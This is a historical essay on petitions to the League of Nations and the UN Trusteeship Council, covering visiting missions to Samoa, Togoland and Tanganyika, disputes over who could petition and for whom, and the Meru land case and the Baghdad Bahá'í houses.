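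At the mission's request, the Samoan leaders had drawn up their own plan. They accepted that New Zealand should have a veto on most subjects, but wanted a right to appeal vetoes to the United Nations. The mission recommended only that New Zealand mention each veto in its annual report. This would have let the Trusteeship Council ask questions about a veto months later, but the Samoan legislature would still have had no way to overturn one. The mission said it had no authority regarding Eastern Samoa, because the American islands were not a trust territory.

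On 27 August, as the mission was about to leave, New Zealand's acting prime minister, Walter Nash, announced the government's plans in Parliament. The plans also included a Council of State with the three *Fautua*, and a legislature in which 14 Samoans would outnumber five Europeans and six officials. Parliament passed the reforms before the end of the year.

It is hard to say how much of this the mission caused. New Zealand had invited the mission and, according to the mission, was already considering reforms before it arrived. Fraser had chaired the committee on trusteeship at the conference that wrote the UN Charter, and had pressed for self-government to be an explicit aim. While the members toured the islands, New Zealand officials were holding their own talks with the chiefs. The similarity of the two plans is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because the mission and the government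 had shared their thinking with each other. The mission also listed its own visit among the things that had delayed progress in Samoa.

The mission probably helped the chiefs and New Zealand reach an agreement. The chiefs were reluctant to accept an offer from New Zealand in case the United Nations later recommended a better one. If both sides had waited for the Trusteeship Council and then the General Assembly to consider the mission's report, New Zealand's parliament could not have acted until after its 1948 session. The mission's members therefore told both sides informally what they were likely to recommend. Nash said the members had greatly helped the government examine the position. A trustee could not have given the chiefs the same assurance about its own offer, since they would have had no reason to believe it.

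### From the first mission to independence

The UN plebiscite commissioner's report (United Nations, 1961) describes the later steps. Samoans again asked the 1950 mission for immediate self-government, and it also thought they were not ready. It suggested an executive council so that they could share in running the government, and New Zealand provided for one in 1952. Shortly before the 1953 mission arrived, New Zealand's prime minister proposed a convention to plan a constitution for a future Samoan state. The convention met in late 1954. By mid-1956 the two sides had agreed on most of a plan for self-government in 1960, and the 1956 mission praised the timetable as the most important result of their talks.

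Fiame Mata'afa became Samoa's first prime minister in October 1959. On 9 May 1961, Samoa's adult citizens voted in a plebiscite on the constitution and on independence. Independence followed on 1 January 1962, more than fifteen years after the petition.

Regular missions may have quickened the pace a little, since a government that expects inspectors has a reason to show them progress. New Zealand's announcement just before the 1953 visit fits this explanation, but it could have had other reasons for the timing. Throughout these years the missions advised a government that already accepted self-government for Samoa and never had to be persuaded of it.

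### France and the word "special"

France was less willing to host visiting missions. Late in 1954 the General Assembly asked the Trusteeship Council to send a special mission to British and French Togoland to study whether they should unite and what should happen to the British part. El Salvador, India and Syria proposed that a single mission do both this study and the regular inspection due in 1955.

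France's delegate answered that his government could not agree to a special mission. According to the United Nations survey, he argued that Article 87 allowed only periodic, regular visits. France would accept the study only if the regular mission carried it out as part of its normal work. The sponsors rewrote their proposal to suit him, and the Council adopted it by 11 votes to none, with one abstention.

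The French argument was legally weak. Article 87 also permitted "other actions" that conformed to the trusteeship agreements, and rule 97 of the Council's rules of procedure provided for special investigations. The Council had sent Sayre to Samoa to investigate a single petition. But rule 97 required the trustee's agreement, so France could have stopped a special mission even if its reading of the Charter was wrong.

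Despite the change in wording, the mission visited both territories and wrote a special report on unification. France then told the Council that it was not an administering authority directly concerned, although the report contained conclusions about French Togoland. The principle mattered more for emergencies, because if a trustee could insist that every visit be a regular one, inspectors might have to wait up to three years after a riot or a wave of arrests before they could investigate.

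### A date for Tanganyika

The mission that toured East Africa from July to October 1954 disagreed with the trustee. Reid of New Zealand chaired it, and the other members were Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. In its report on Tanganyika, the mission said that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years and recommended a timetable. It also proposed that, after three years, Africans should have more of the legislature's unofficial seats than either Europeans or Asians. At the time, the three groups had equal shares of those seats, although Africans were about 99 per cent of the population. Reid dissented from the main recommendations.

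Alan Lennox-Boyd, Britain's colonial secretary, told the House of Commons that a timetable was "wholly unacceptable". According to Hansard (1955), he quoted the government's view that an "accumulated substructure of error" tended to undermine the whole report. He emphasized the chairman's dissent and complained that the mission had given too much weight to Nyerere's party, the Tanganyika African National Union, and too little to chiefs and elected councils. He said that the United Nations could inquire into Tanganyika and that Britain had to give it every facility, but that the British government alone would decide which recommendations to carry out.

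Jaipal, who also represented India on the Trusteeship Council, defended the report there on 8 March. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of Tanganyika* (1955) records his arguments. The General Assembly had asked Britain to estimate how long Tanganyika would need, and Britain had not replied, so the mission gave its own estimate. The mission had raised the matter with the governor, who thought London a better place to discuss it. There the colonial secretary told the Salvadoran member, in terms that ended the conversation, that Britain opposed the idea. Jaipal found this hard to understand from a government that had voted for a much shorter trusteeship in Italian-run Somaliland. He answered the charge of bias by saying that the members had recorded every view put to them and could hardly record the views of people they had not met.

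The French delegate, Bargues, opposed a target date for self-government because he thought it difficult and dangerous to set one so far ahead. His own estimate was close to the mission's: perhaps a quarter of a century, even on an optimistic view. They disagreed mainly about making the estimate official, because Tanganyikans could then have held Britain to it.

Some of Britain's critics at home also had doubts. In the Commons on 7 April 1955, Eirene White, an opposition MP who wanted faster political progress, argued that Tanganyika might be ready well before the distant target date, which would then hold it back (Hansard, 1955). She also thought the mission had said too little about the territory's need for roads, water and outside money.

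Sears had endorsed the timetable as an individual, and Britain and Belgium protested strongly to Washington. The US State Department, by its own account, instructed him to tell the Council that his government did not consider a timetable realistic or practical for Tanganyika at that stage. Rule 96 had made him responsible only to the Council during the tour, but after it he again had to follow his government's instructions. Without American support, the proposal had little chance in a Council where a tie meant defeat.

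On 25 March the UN Trusteeship Council (1955) adopted its resolution on the mission's reports. Lennox-Boyd told the Commons on 4 May that the Council had not endorsed the main political recommendations, in particular the timetable (Hansard, 1955). Timetables remained a sensitive subject. In a later letter, Sears wrote that it would be "a little unbecoming" for Britain to protest at the United States joining other nations in asking it merely to consider a course of action, a request that touched in a limited way on what he called "the sacrosanct subject of timetables".

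Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, a little over seven years after the mission's visit. The proposal that Britain had called unrealistic was far too cautious. White's worry proved the best founded, although a target of 1975 or 1980 would have been easy to bring forward, and setting one in 1955 would at least have committed Britain to something.

The report's findings were more useful than its main recommendation. That March, the Soviet delegate, Kartsev, drew on the mission's account of land the government had transferred to Europeans when he questioned a witness in the UN Trusteeship Council. In some areas, a few hundred Europeans held at least as much land as hundreds of thousands of Africans cultivated. A petitioner could have made the same claim, but it was harder to dismiss as a grievance in a report signed by four people from four governments.

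### What visitors could miss

The Samoan mission spent almost eight weeks in a small country. In 1956 the regular Pacific mission spent 13 days there. The 1955 mission had 32 days in the French Cameroons, a far larger territory, and could not look at all its letters individually. On a visit of that length, members could hold public meetings in the main towns, see some hospitals and schools, and privately interview people who came forward. They had little chance to return to a village and check whether an official had punished someone for talking to them.

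Local officials helped the missions to get around, and the visitors probably could not have travelled through Tanganyika or New Guinea without them. This gave the trustee some influence over what the missions saw, because the officials who chose the route also determined which villages the missions passed. Private meetings were the obvious remedy, and the Samoan mission used them well, but people who feared the district officer may also have feared being seen at the house where the mission was staying.

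Relying on officials could also damage a mission's report. Britain attacked the Tanganyika report for inaccuracies, including some in its account of how the Meru people had lost their land. Jaipal replied that the members had taken those facts from statements by district commissioners and a British report on land. He accepted that some details might be wrong, but said that officials and others had supplied them. A mission with only a few weeks in a territory could not check everything the government told it, and the government could later cite the mistakes as a reason to disregard the rest of the report.

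However diligent a mission was, it could not investigate what happened in the long interval before the next visit. The East African tour ended in October 1954. On 29 October the governor of Tanganyika, acting with his council, ordered the confiscation of the assets of the African National Union's provincial branch at Mwanza. The registrar of societies had refused to register the branch on the ground that it was being used, or was likely to be used, in ways that threatened peace and good government. John Hynd, an MP who said the branch had some 3,000 members, asked repeatedly what it had done. Lennox-Boyd answered that saying more would not be in the public interest. There is no evidence that officials had waited for the mission to leave, but if its members had been in the territory a few weeks later, they could have gone to Mwanza and asked. Under the three-year rotation, the next regular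 mission to East Africa was due in 1957.

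## Who counted as speaking for the inhabitants

When the registrar of societies in Tanganyika refused to register the African National Union's branch at Mwanza, its members could no longer complain through a lawful organisation, though each could still write to the United Nations individually. Supervisors often failed to separate two questions: whether they should accept a letter from an organisation like this and, if so, how many inhabitants they should take it to speak for.

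Standing is the right to have a supervisor examine one's complaint, and representativeness is the extent to which a complainant speaks for other people. If soldiers burn down a woman's house, she has standing even if all her neighbours support the soldiers. If she adds that the whole country wants the soldiers to leave, it is fair to ask how she knows what other people think.

Some petitioners spoke only for themselves. The Ottoman History Podcast (2013) describes Louis Yusuf Ghaleb of Bikfaya in Lebanon, who petitioned the Mandates Commission and the French authorities between 1920 and 1929. He wanted compensation for war losses as a person of Lebanese origin in Serbia. His case depended on what he had lost and who owed him for it, so supporting signatures would not have strengthened it.

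A trustee benefits when the supervisor requires proof of support before considering a complaint. In a territory with few elections, the petitioner cannot easily supply that proof, while the trustee decides which parties and meetings are lawful. The requirement also shifts discussion from the trustee's conduct to the petitioner's following or character. The Commission's doubts about Nelson's motives had this effect, as did France's challenge to Togney's claim to speak for an assembly. Britain challenged the Meru petitioners of Tanganyika in a similar way.

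When a petitioner says what a people wants, it matters how many of them share that wish. Olympio told the United Nations that a million Ewe wished to live together, and under the Charter the freely expressed wishes of the inhabitants counted. The supervising body needs to test such a claim, as the 1947 mission did in Samoa. If the petitioner cannot prove it, the body should give the claim less weight but still hear the petitioner.

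### Emigrants and friends abroad

Under the League's rules, inhabitants had to petition through the mandatory power, while everyone else could write to Geneva. The definition of an inhabitant therefore affected the route a petition took, but not whether someone could petition. The 1928 file in the *Petitions procedure* inventory concerns this definition.

Residence was the simplest test, but it would have treated people from the same territory differently. A shopkeeper in Damascus would have had to submit his complaint through the French, while his brother in Paris could have sent one directly to the League. Someone the mandatory power had deported, like Nelson, would also have gained this direct route. A test based on origin would have removed these differences, but emigrants all over the world would then have had to complain through a government they did not live under.

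Syrians abroad quickly objected to the procedure. *Transnational Rebellion* (Bailony 2015), a history of the Syrian revolt of 1925–27, cites a letter to the president of the League Council from Najib Armanazi, a law graduate and secretary of an association of young Syrians in Paris. He wrote it five days after the Council adopted the rules, and it reached the League through the French foreign minister. Armanazi thought the procedure did "violence to law and justice" because the mandatory power would see petitions before the League did.

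Emigrants had experience of campaigning by petition. Arsan (2012), in *‘This age is the age of associations’*, studied three campaigns that Middle Eastern activists ran from Paris, New York and Cairo in the years around the First World War. The organisers thought of their people as one political community, wherever its members lived, and used their associations to address other nations on its behalf by petition and telegram. Many of these methods dated from the last decades of Ottoman rule. Arsan cites a power of attorney that Chékri Ghanem and a colleague named Khairallah received in July 1912, which suggests that activists already saw a need to prove their authority.

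The organisers held that a Syrian in New York belonged to the people whose future the League was supervising and had as much right to an opinion as a Syrian in Aleppo. The emigrant, however, would not have to live with the consequences. That is a reason to be careful about an emigrant's political demands, but it has no bearing on whether a report of a burned village is true.

The issue became urgent in 1925, when a revolt spread through Syria and French forces bombarded Damascus in October. Protests reached Geneva from Syrians in Germany, Egypt and the Americas. When the Commission met in Rome the following February to consider the French mandate, its members were surprised that hardly any petitions came from inside Syria. Jacques Doriot, a Communist deputy in the French parliament, had suggested a reason in December when, according to Bailony, he asked how the League could expect Syrians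 to send their complaints to the government that had bombarded them.

Syrians at home knew what their neighbours thought but had to send their complaints through France. Emigrants could write without going through France, but France could say that they had lost touch. The emigrants also disagreed among themselves. The Syro-Palestinian Congress, based in Geneva and Cairo, claimed to express the hopes of Syrians and Lebanese at home, but Lebanese nationalist groups abroad contradicted it.

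The Commission could learn from the petitions without knowing which side had more supporters. Bailony found that it drew many of its questions to the French representative, Robert de Caix, from specific allegations in them. It paid most attention to a petition that the Congress had sent a few weeks before the bombardment. Van Rees, the Dutch member, regretted that the evidence was too thin for him to weigh the complaints. He needed a way to test the allegations, such as questioning the petitioners, and a count of the Congress's supporters would not have given him one. The League's procedure, however, did not provide for hearings.

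Governments seldom had to prove that they had popular support. The morning after the bombardment of Damascus, the German consul there protested on behalf of the whole consular corps that France had left foreigners unprotected. He could do so because a government had appointed him, and nobody would have expected him to collect signatures. People without a state of their own had only recently gained any way to address an international body. Wheatley (2017), in *Spectral Legal Personality in Interwar International Law*, describes a meeting of German international lawyers in May 1926 at which Godehard Josef Ebers, a professor from Cologne, asked whether anyone except a state could appear independently before such bodies, and remarked that the previous century had hardly considered the question. *International Society by Law*, a conference paper on the period, describes petitions to the League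 as a way around the state's monopoly on international representation.

Petitioners sometimes claimed more support than they could have measured. The League of Nations' *Question de la Syrie (Mandate for Syria)*, an archive inventory, lists a protest against the creation of Greater Lebanon from a committee in Haifa "representing the majority of the inhabitants of Beirut". It is hard to see how a committee in Palestine could have known what most people in Beirut wanted. Syrian students in Berlin, who protested about the bombardment of Damascus in November 1925, claimed to speak only for the Syrian communities in Germany. Their letter was weak evidence of opinion in Syria, but it asked whether France would have to account for the bombardment, and that question needed an answer whoever raised it.

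The League also accepted petitions from people who were neither inhabitants nor emigrants writing about their own country. According to the League of Nations minutes, the petition about Wan Cabrera of Saipan came from Kashichiro Masakiyo. It was worth checking whether Cabrera had agreed to it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Arabs Ask Cancelling of Mandate* reports that a Syrian delegation under Emir Shekib Arslan petitioned against the mandate for Palestine.

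### The lawyer and the clergyman

Who counted as an inhabitant mattered much less under the United Nations. Rule 77 of its 1947 rules accepted petitions from "inhabitants of Trust Territories or other parties", and all petitioners could write directly to New York, so a society in London or an exile in Cairo had the same standing on paper as a farmer in Togoland.

Residence mattered again when people asked to speak. Rule 80, which governed hearings, did not limit them to inhabitants, yet all six requests that the Trusteeship Council granted in 1955 and 1956 came from residents of the territories. Early in 1955 the Council refused to let an organisation in British Togoland send a lawyer who lived elsewhere.

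The organisation was in the territory, so its connection with Togoland was not in doubt, and the lawyer would only have been its agent. Courts do not expect a barrister to live where the client does. Under rule 74, the trustee could also send an agent, a special representative who had to be well informed about the territory but did not have to live there.

It was reasonable to prefer a resident. Council members wanted to ask about conditions in Togoland, and a lawyer who had never lived there might have had to guess at many of the answers. He might also have pursued a cause of his own. But the Council could have given less weight to anything he did not know at first hand, and it could have asked for written authority from the organisation to check that he spoke for it. It would still have learned more from him than it did by hearing nobody.

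In the case of South West Africa, the General Assembly accepted an outside spokesman, the English clergyman Michael Scott, who spoke on behalf of the territory's African inhabitants. According to papers published by the International Court of Justice, the Assembly took note of his statements in December 1955 and sent them to its Committee on South West Africa. If the Assembly had insisted on a resident, South Africa could have influenced who spoke by controlling who could travel.

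Outside spokesmen can give a misleading picture of opinion. Scartozzi argues that the people who can afford to address the Fourth Committee today are not a representative sample of the remaining territories' populations, and he doubts that hearing so many of them is useful. His criticism is strong if the Committee wants to know what most people in a territory think, because it cannot learn that from volunteers, but much weaker if a petitioner has come to report a particular wrong.

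### The dissolved organisations of the French Cameroons

In 1955 France dissolved and outlawed several political organisations in the French Cameroons. The best known was the Union des Populations du Cameroun, which campaigned for independence and for reunification with the British Cameroons. The organisations and the French administration blamed each other for violent incidents in the territory that April and May. Some of the organisations had petitions pending at the UN when France dissolved them, and their supporters continued to write to the UN.

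The visiting mission that arrived in October declined to receive letters sent through the dissolved organisations because of those organisations' legal status under French law, even though the letters might have contained complaints from individuals about lost property or imprisoned relatives.

Early in 1956 the Council's Standing Committee on Petitions took up the petitions that had arrived before the dissolution. According to the United Nations survey of practice under Article 87, some members thought that the Council could not communicate with bodies that had lost their legal standing, but that the committee still had to recommend some action on each petition. The committee adopted a Belgian proposal, by four votes to two in each case, to omit its usual references to the petitioners and only note the French government's observations.

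The committee had found a way to finish its work without acknowledging the petitioners. Each of these resolutions recorded the reply of the government under complaint, but no longer addressed that reply to anyone. The petitions had been valid when they arrived, and the only thing that had changed since was the petitioners' position under French law, which France itself had altered.

The Secretary-General had to tell petitioners what the Council had done, but many of his staff's letters to the dissolved organisations had come back as undeliverable. He asked the Council for guidance. France suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, and India supported the idea. The Soviet Union added that he should report back if too many of those letters were also returned. The Council took no final decision, but the Secretary-General followed the French suggestion.

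France deserves credit for proposing this sensible solution. In doing so, it also undercut the argument for leaving the petitioners out of the resolutions, since it recognised that the people behind the petitions still existed and were entitled to a reply. But the solution carried a risk for them, because a letter from the United Nations, delivered by a French-run postal service, could draw attention to someone who had signed for an organisation that was now illegal.

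At the same session, three of the dissolved organisations asked the Council to hear their representatives. The Council refused by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The members who voted against cited the dissolution.

Fourteen members took part in that vote, so seven must have been administering authorities, enough to defeat the request with a tie. The organisations therefore needed at least one of the seven to abstain or vote against France.

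### Should a ban end the right to complain?

France had a serious case. It was responsible for order in the territory and regarded the organisations as a threat to it. If a UN mission had dealt with them openly, many Cameroonians might have concluded that the United Nations considered the ban invalid. Members of a dissolved organisation also could not lawfully meet to choose or disown their leaders, so anyone could claim to speak for it in New York. And France had not forbidden former members to petition as individuals.

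Rule 77 did not require a petitioner to have legal status in the territory. The phrase "other parties" covered societies abroad that the French administration had never registered. If a committee in London could petition about the French Cameroons, a Cameroonian organisation presumably could too. Even if it could not, its former officers were inhabitants and could sign a petition under any letterhead.

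The Council's rules also let people petition against legislation as incompatible with the Charter, which listed respect for human rights among the aims of trusteeship. A member of a dissolved party might reasonably have wanted to argue that the dissolution was itself incompatible with the Charter. The party was in the best position to make this case because it had the records and knew why France had acted. But the Council refused to hear the party because France had dissolved it, so the party could not challenge its own dissolution there.

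Individual petitions could only partly replace petitions from organisations. An organisation could gather accounts from many villages and notice that the same official appeared in all of them. It could share the cost of a fare to New York, and it could put its own name on a complaint so that a frightened farmer did not have to be the main accuser.

The worry about impostors is better founded, but it concerns how representative the organisations were. The ban made it hard to find out how many people still supported them, so the Council had good reason to doubt any claim that they spoke for the whole country, but no reason to conclude that they spoke for no one. Governments rarely ban organisations that have no following. Lauterpacht reasoned in relation to South West Africa that a government that obstructs supervision should not benefit from the gaps it creates, and the same reasoning applies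 here.

The accusation of violence is the hardest part of the case. A supervisor may refuse a public platform to people who are organising attacks, but it should make that decision itself, after examining the evidence and the accused group's answer. It should still read the group's complaints, because an organisation can be guilty of violence and also be right that the police have shot unarmed people. The Council's rules allowed it to examine oral petitions in private, so members could have questioned the organisations' representatives without giving them a public platform.

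A trustee should therefore not be able to end a complainant's standing by banning it. The Council could have accepted the letters as petitions from the people who signed them, kept the organisation's name in the record, and invited France to explain why it doubted the organisation's following. The Council moved some way towards this in mid-1956, when about 500 personal complaints, taken from a mass of letters that included those sent through the dissolved organisations, went forward as petitions, but it had already turned down the hearings.

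### A place in the Council's work

A petitioner who won a hearing spoke about one petition and then left. The Council's rules allowed specialised agencies of the United Nations, and member states that had proposed an agenda item, to take part in its discussions without a vote. The trustee's special representative could join the discussion of the trustee's annual report until the Council turned to its own conclusions. The rules gave no similar right to the inhabitants of the territory under discussion.

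In 1954 the General Assembly tried to give the indigenous inhabitants a larger part in the Trusteeship Council's work. Its resolution 853 included recommendations on the instructions the Council should give to visiting missions. The United Nations survey records that the Council, though it worked under the Assembly's authority, did not specifically include these recommendations in the terms of reference of the missions it later sent to Togoland, the Cameroons and the Pacific. It gave those missions the same general terms as earlier ones.

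It would have been proper to require anyone with a regular place in the Council's work to be representative. Someone who speaks for a territory in every discussion, on every subject, needs authority from its inhabitants, which a person with a single grievance does not. That authority would have been hard to obtain, because in most territories only the trustee could have organised an election, and anyone it simply appointed would have been a second representative of the trustee.

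Visiting missions could have helped by asking people whom they wanted to send. This would have been fairly easy in Samoa in 1947, because the district representatives had already met and agreed on a petition. It would have been harder in the French Cameroons in 1955, where France had just outlawed some of the organisations most likely to put forward a candidate.

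## What petitioners obtained

The arguments over who could complain, and for whom, matter mainly because of what a complaint could lead to. The results of a petition can be placed on a scale with five steps:

1. **Receipt.** The supervisor accepts the petition and puts it on record.
2. **A reasoned answer.** The supervisor tells the petitioner what it decided and why.
3. **An inquiry.** The supervisor gathers evidence of its own, by questioning people or by going to look.
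4. **A recommendation.** The supervisor asks the trustee to do something about the complaint.
5. **A change in conduct.** The trustee does something that it would not otherwise have done.

Only the last step can amount to redress, and petitioners may reach it without getting what they asked for. A case can also skip a step. The Mandates Commission refused to hear Nelson, but he then received a reasoned answer in 1928, which condemned him. The Samoans who petitioned in 1946 got an inquiry, recommendations and a new government, although New Zealand was already considering reforms. When Marshall Islanders asked for an end to American nuclear tests in 1954, the Trusteeship Council recommended precautions and compensation, but the tests went on until 1958.

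### The Meru and their land

The Meru live on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika. German officials had given much of the land below them to European settlers, and by the 1920s the Meru were short of room. In 1925 Britain handed eight former German farms to them and their neighbours, the Arusha. A few years later the Meru bought two more with their own money, at Ngare Nanyuki on the north-eastern side of the mountain. This account is from *Meru* (1953), a long letter by an observer living in the district. The letter questions the government's plan for the land but defends its officials against charges of cruelty.

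The plan grew out of a 1947 report by a judge, Mark Wilson, on how to redistribute land around Mount Meru and Kilimanjaro. The government wanted to turn 130,000 acres between the two mountains into a single block of European ranches to supply the territory with meat and milk, which meant that the Meru at Ngare Nanyuki would have to leave. It argued that cattle disease would be easier to control in a single block and assumed that Africans could not ranch to the necessary standard.

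The government offered the Meru more land than they would give up. In exchange for two farms covering 5,800 acres, they would get about 11,000 acres that the government was taking back from Europeans and another 18,000 acres at Kingori, a few miles away, where it laid a water pipe and built cattle dips. It also offered compensation, free transport, food and a year without tax. But the Meru said that Kingori had no river and was full of tsetse flies, which carry a fatal cattle disease. They also said that they had always kept Kingori in reserve for their own use. If so, part of the government's offer was land they already considered theirs.

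The government had the consent of the Meru chief, Sante, then the tribe's only officially recognised authority. He agreed reluctantly, but did not change his mind when his advisory council opposed the plan. According to the letter, local people said that a group of settlers led by a Major du Toit had thought up the plan and that the district's own officers were against it. This is hearsay, but Britain's delegate later confirmed at the United Nations that a Mr Du Toit was among the farmers who had moved onto the land.

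### An eviction before an answer

In August 1951 the Meru Citizens' Union, which led the opposition, asked the Trusteeship Council to stop the plan. Tanganyika's legislature then passed a special ordinance that allowed the government to remove people by force. Between 17 November and 12 December officials cleared the two farms. They destroyed almost 500 huts and impounded the cattle, sheep and goats, while most of the inhabitants sat under the trees some way off. Only 21 families went straight to Kingori, and only one Meru claimed compensation.

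The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952) reproduces Britain's comments on the petition, which Britain sent to New York with a letter dated 22 December, ten days after the eviction ended. Britain said the move affected 350 taxpayers and their families, while the petition had said 3,000 families. It said the petitioners could claim at most to speak for the people of Ngare Nanyuki, and that nobody had protested until very recently. The tribe had already received land under the plan, so Britain would not let a section of it refuse to carry out "their part of the bargain". It asked the Council to decide that no action was necessary.

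Britain did not mention the eviction in its comments. It referred to the people "at present living" in the area and promised compensation to those who would be moving. Officials may have drafted the comments before the huts came down, but nobody had corrected them by the time the UN issued the document on 11 January 1952. A delegate who relied on the document would have thought there was still time to prevent the move.

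Britain's point about representativeness applied only to the claim that the Meru as a whole rejected the exchange. The people of Ngare Nanyuki were the ones losing their homes, whatever the rest of the tribe thought.

The Labour MP Fenner Brockway asked in the House of Commons whether the government had evicted the Meru while their appeal was pending. According to Hansard (1952), the colonial secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, replied on 16 July that this was not "an accurate description of events", but did not say what was wrong with it. The dates support Brockway, since the Council took up the petition on 30 June 1952, more than six months after the farms were empty. Unlike a court, the Council could not order both sides to leave things as they were until it had ruled, so a trustee that expected criticism had an incentive to finish quickly.

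### Japhet in New York

Kirilo Japhet, the Citizens' Union's secretary and a former medical assistant, and Earle Seaton, a lawyer from the nearby town of Moshi, came to New York to represent the union at the hearing. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Onzième session, 451e séance* (1952) shows that Khalidy of Iraq presided on 21 July. In 1947 he had argued that nobody should have to submit a complaint about a person through that same person.

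The next day the Council adopted a resolution, reprinted in Hansard (1952), by eight votes to one (the Soviet Union), with two abstentions. Like most of the Council's replies, it begins by drawing the petitioners' attention to the trustee's observations. The Council regretted that Britain had found it necessary to move the Meru and that it had used force. It urged generous compensation and help with resettlement, but did not ask Britain to give the land back. It also recognised that the plan as a whole benefited most Africans in the area, and recommended an "educational campaign" to convince the Meru that moving was desirable.

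In the strongest passage of its resolution, the Council said that Britain should not move other African communities in future schemes without "a clear expression of their collective consent". The passage condemned what had happened at Ngare Nanyuki but did not require Britain to undo it. The governor told Tanganyika's legislature that nothing in the resolution conflicted with what his government was already doing.

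Japhet then went to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where members questioned him closely on 1 December. According to the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952), New Zealand's delegate asked why rainfall differed so much between two places nine to twenty miles apart. Japhet explained that Ngare Nanyuki lay higher up a steep slope, near forests that drew rain. Asked about the courts, he said the special ordinance would have prevented them from helping. He also said officials had arrested Meru leaders when people refused to prepare Kingori for settlement, and released them only when the tribe agreed to supply young men for the work.

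The hearing also showed that the two sides disagreed about the amount of land lost partly because they were measuring different areas. The Meru had told the United Nations that they had lost more than 70,000 acres, which the 1953 letter writer called false because the two farms covered only 5,800. Japhet told the committee that the farms were a small part of a larger reserve from which the government had removed the tribe, and that about a quarter of the 3,000 people affected had lived on them. He cited a newspaper announcement that some 78,000 acres would go to thirteen Europeans. The number of people and the deaths remained in dispute. Britain counted about 1,500 people, not 3,000, and the letter writer rejected Japhet's statement that 64 people had died as a result of the eviction. The committee had no investigators to send, so its members had to choose between the two accounts or vote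 without settling the dispute.

Britain's delegate, Mathieson, thanked the Meru representatives for their careful answers, which he called largely accurate. He accused a small group of "stubborn conservatism" and said Britain had to develop Tanganyika for about eight million people. He pointed out that Europeans had given up more land than Africans and that the Council had rejected a petition from a European farmer. Japhet had already said that nearly all those European farms were empty, and that the one owner still living on hers had received compensation through the High Court.

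The committee sided with Japhet. According to Hansard (1952), it voted 32 to 17, with three abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution inviting Britain to return the land.

### The vote of 21 December

The draft still needed a two-thirds majority in the full Assembly, as was required on trusteeship questions. The UN General Assembly's *Plenary Meeting* (1952) records the debate. Britain's minister, Selwyn Lloyd, argued that every government sometimes has to take land for the public good, and said that African ministers in the Gold Coast had ordered diseased cocoa trees cut down against the farmers' wishes. He added that Britain could not accept the draft and that "if it is adopted, it will not be implemented".

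The draft received 28 votes in favour and 20 against, with 10 abstentions, four short of the 32 needed for a two-thirds majority. In the committee, where a simple majority was enough, it had been one vote short of two-thirds.

Seven countries, including Sweden, Uruguay and New Zealand, had proposed a milder text. It repeated the Council's regrets, suggested an experimental farm where the Meru could learn modern cattle-raising, and told the Council to report back to the Assembly. Lloyd had promised not to vote against it. The Assembly first struck out a paragraph on relief and compensation, which won 27 votes to 19 but needed two-thirds. It then tied 21 to 21 on the rest, with 16 abstentions, so the Meru left without any resolution from the Assembly.

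Most of the votes against the milder text came from countries that had wanted the land returned. Mendoza of Guatemala said that a weak resolution would endorse the eviction, while passing none would allow for later action. The Dutch delegate, Riemens, blamed this minority for sending the Meru home with nothing. His complaint was partly fair, because the milder text would have obliged Britain to account, a year later, for its treatment of the Meru. But it offered them improvements to an exchange they had rejected from the start. Japhet told the Council the next year that the tribe would not accept compensation or any other scheme, so Mendoza's position was closer to what the petitioners wanted.

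Mendoza had also warned that people who had heard the United Nations say yes would not understand if it then said no. His remarks on their level of culture were condescending, but at least one Meru leader did react as he predicted. The leader had celebrated the committee's vote and at first refused to believe the news from the Assembly.

Japhet appealed to the Trusteeship Council again on 9 July 1953 and asked its members what he should tell his people. The Council again declined to recommend the land's return. It took note of his statement by six votes to none, with four abstentions, and adjourned the debate.

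### What followed in Tanganyika

The Meru did obtain political changes that they had not petitioned for. Chief Sante resigned late in 1952. Early the next year a committee began work on a new constitution for the tribe, and the Citizens' Union nominated 16 of its 18 members. The committee agreed on a council of 49 and took away the chief's power to judge cases. On 25 July 1953 the taxpayers elected a new chief by secret ballot, using coloured cards that matched portraits of the candidates so that people who could not read could vote. After these changes, an unpopular chief could no longer sign away the tribe's land on his own.

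The letter writer was certain that officials meant the constitution to counter the bitterness over the eviction. It is harder to judge how much the United Nations contributed. The administration's urgent problem was how to govern a hostile tribe, and it would have faced that without any hearing in New York. But according to *Meru*, the hearings raised hopes and strengthened the resistance, which made the Citizens' Union harder to ignore.

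By mid-1953 the government hoped the land was no longer a pressing issue. Japhet, meanwhile, was becoming a national figure. In The Citizen's *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, a Tanzanian columnist recalls an interview with Japhet in old age. Japhet said that after his trip to New York he had consulted Nyerere and other leaders of the Tanganyika African Association, a forerunner of the party Nyerere later led. With their support he toured the country and used the land case to attack colonial rule. The columnist calls the case the rallying point of the nationalist movement.

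This account is one man's later recollection of what another man remembered about events four decades earlier. The column wrongly reports that the United Nations adopted a resolution in the Meru's favour, which it says Britain then ignored. A victory in New York made a better story for a nationalist meeting, and the committee's vote gave it some basis. Japhet and Seaton later published their own account, *The Meru Land Case* (1967).

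### A house in Baghdad

The Bahá'ís of Baghdad had a much easier case because Britain, the trustee, agreed with them. Their religion was small, recent and unpopular with the city's Muslims. Its founder, Bahá'u'lláh, had lived in a group of houses there for eleven years, and his followers regarded them as sacred. For safety he had kept his ownership secret and left the houses in a disciple's name. Under the British mandate the Bahá'ís felt secure enough to repair them for open worship, and their Shia neighbours began a campaign to remove them. King Feisal had the Bahá'ís evicted while the case was still in the courts. Iraq's Court of Appeal then awarded the property to the Shia claimants, against the vote of its British president.

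The Bahá'ís petitioned on 11 September 1928, and Britain forwarded the petition on 17 October. In its comments, Britain called the king's action illegal and said the houses had gone to people with "no conceivable claim" to them. According to the League of Nations minutes, Pierre Orts, the Belgian rapporteur, reasoned that the rule against appeals from the courts assumed the courts were impartial, and that the Commission could examine the petition because Britain's own evidence had disproved this assumption.

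On 12 November the members discussed what to recommend. Lugard wanted to warn Iraq that a country capable of such an injustice would probably not qualify for membership of the League. Merlin, the French member, said this would make the League a blackmailer. Rappard proposed asking for the property back. The chairman thought it better to leave Iraq free to find another solution. The Commission decided to ask Britain to call on Iraq to redress the "denial of justice" without delay. It also proposed telling the petitioners that their complaint was just.

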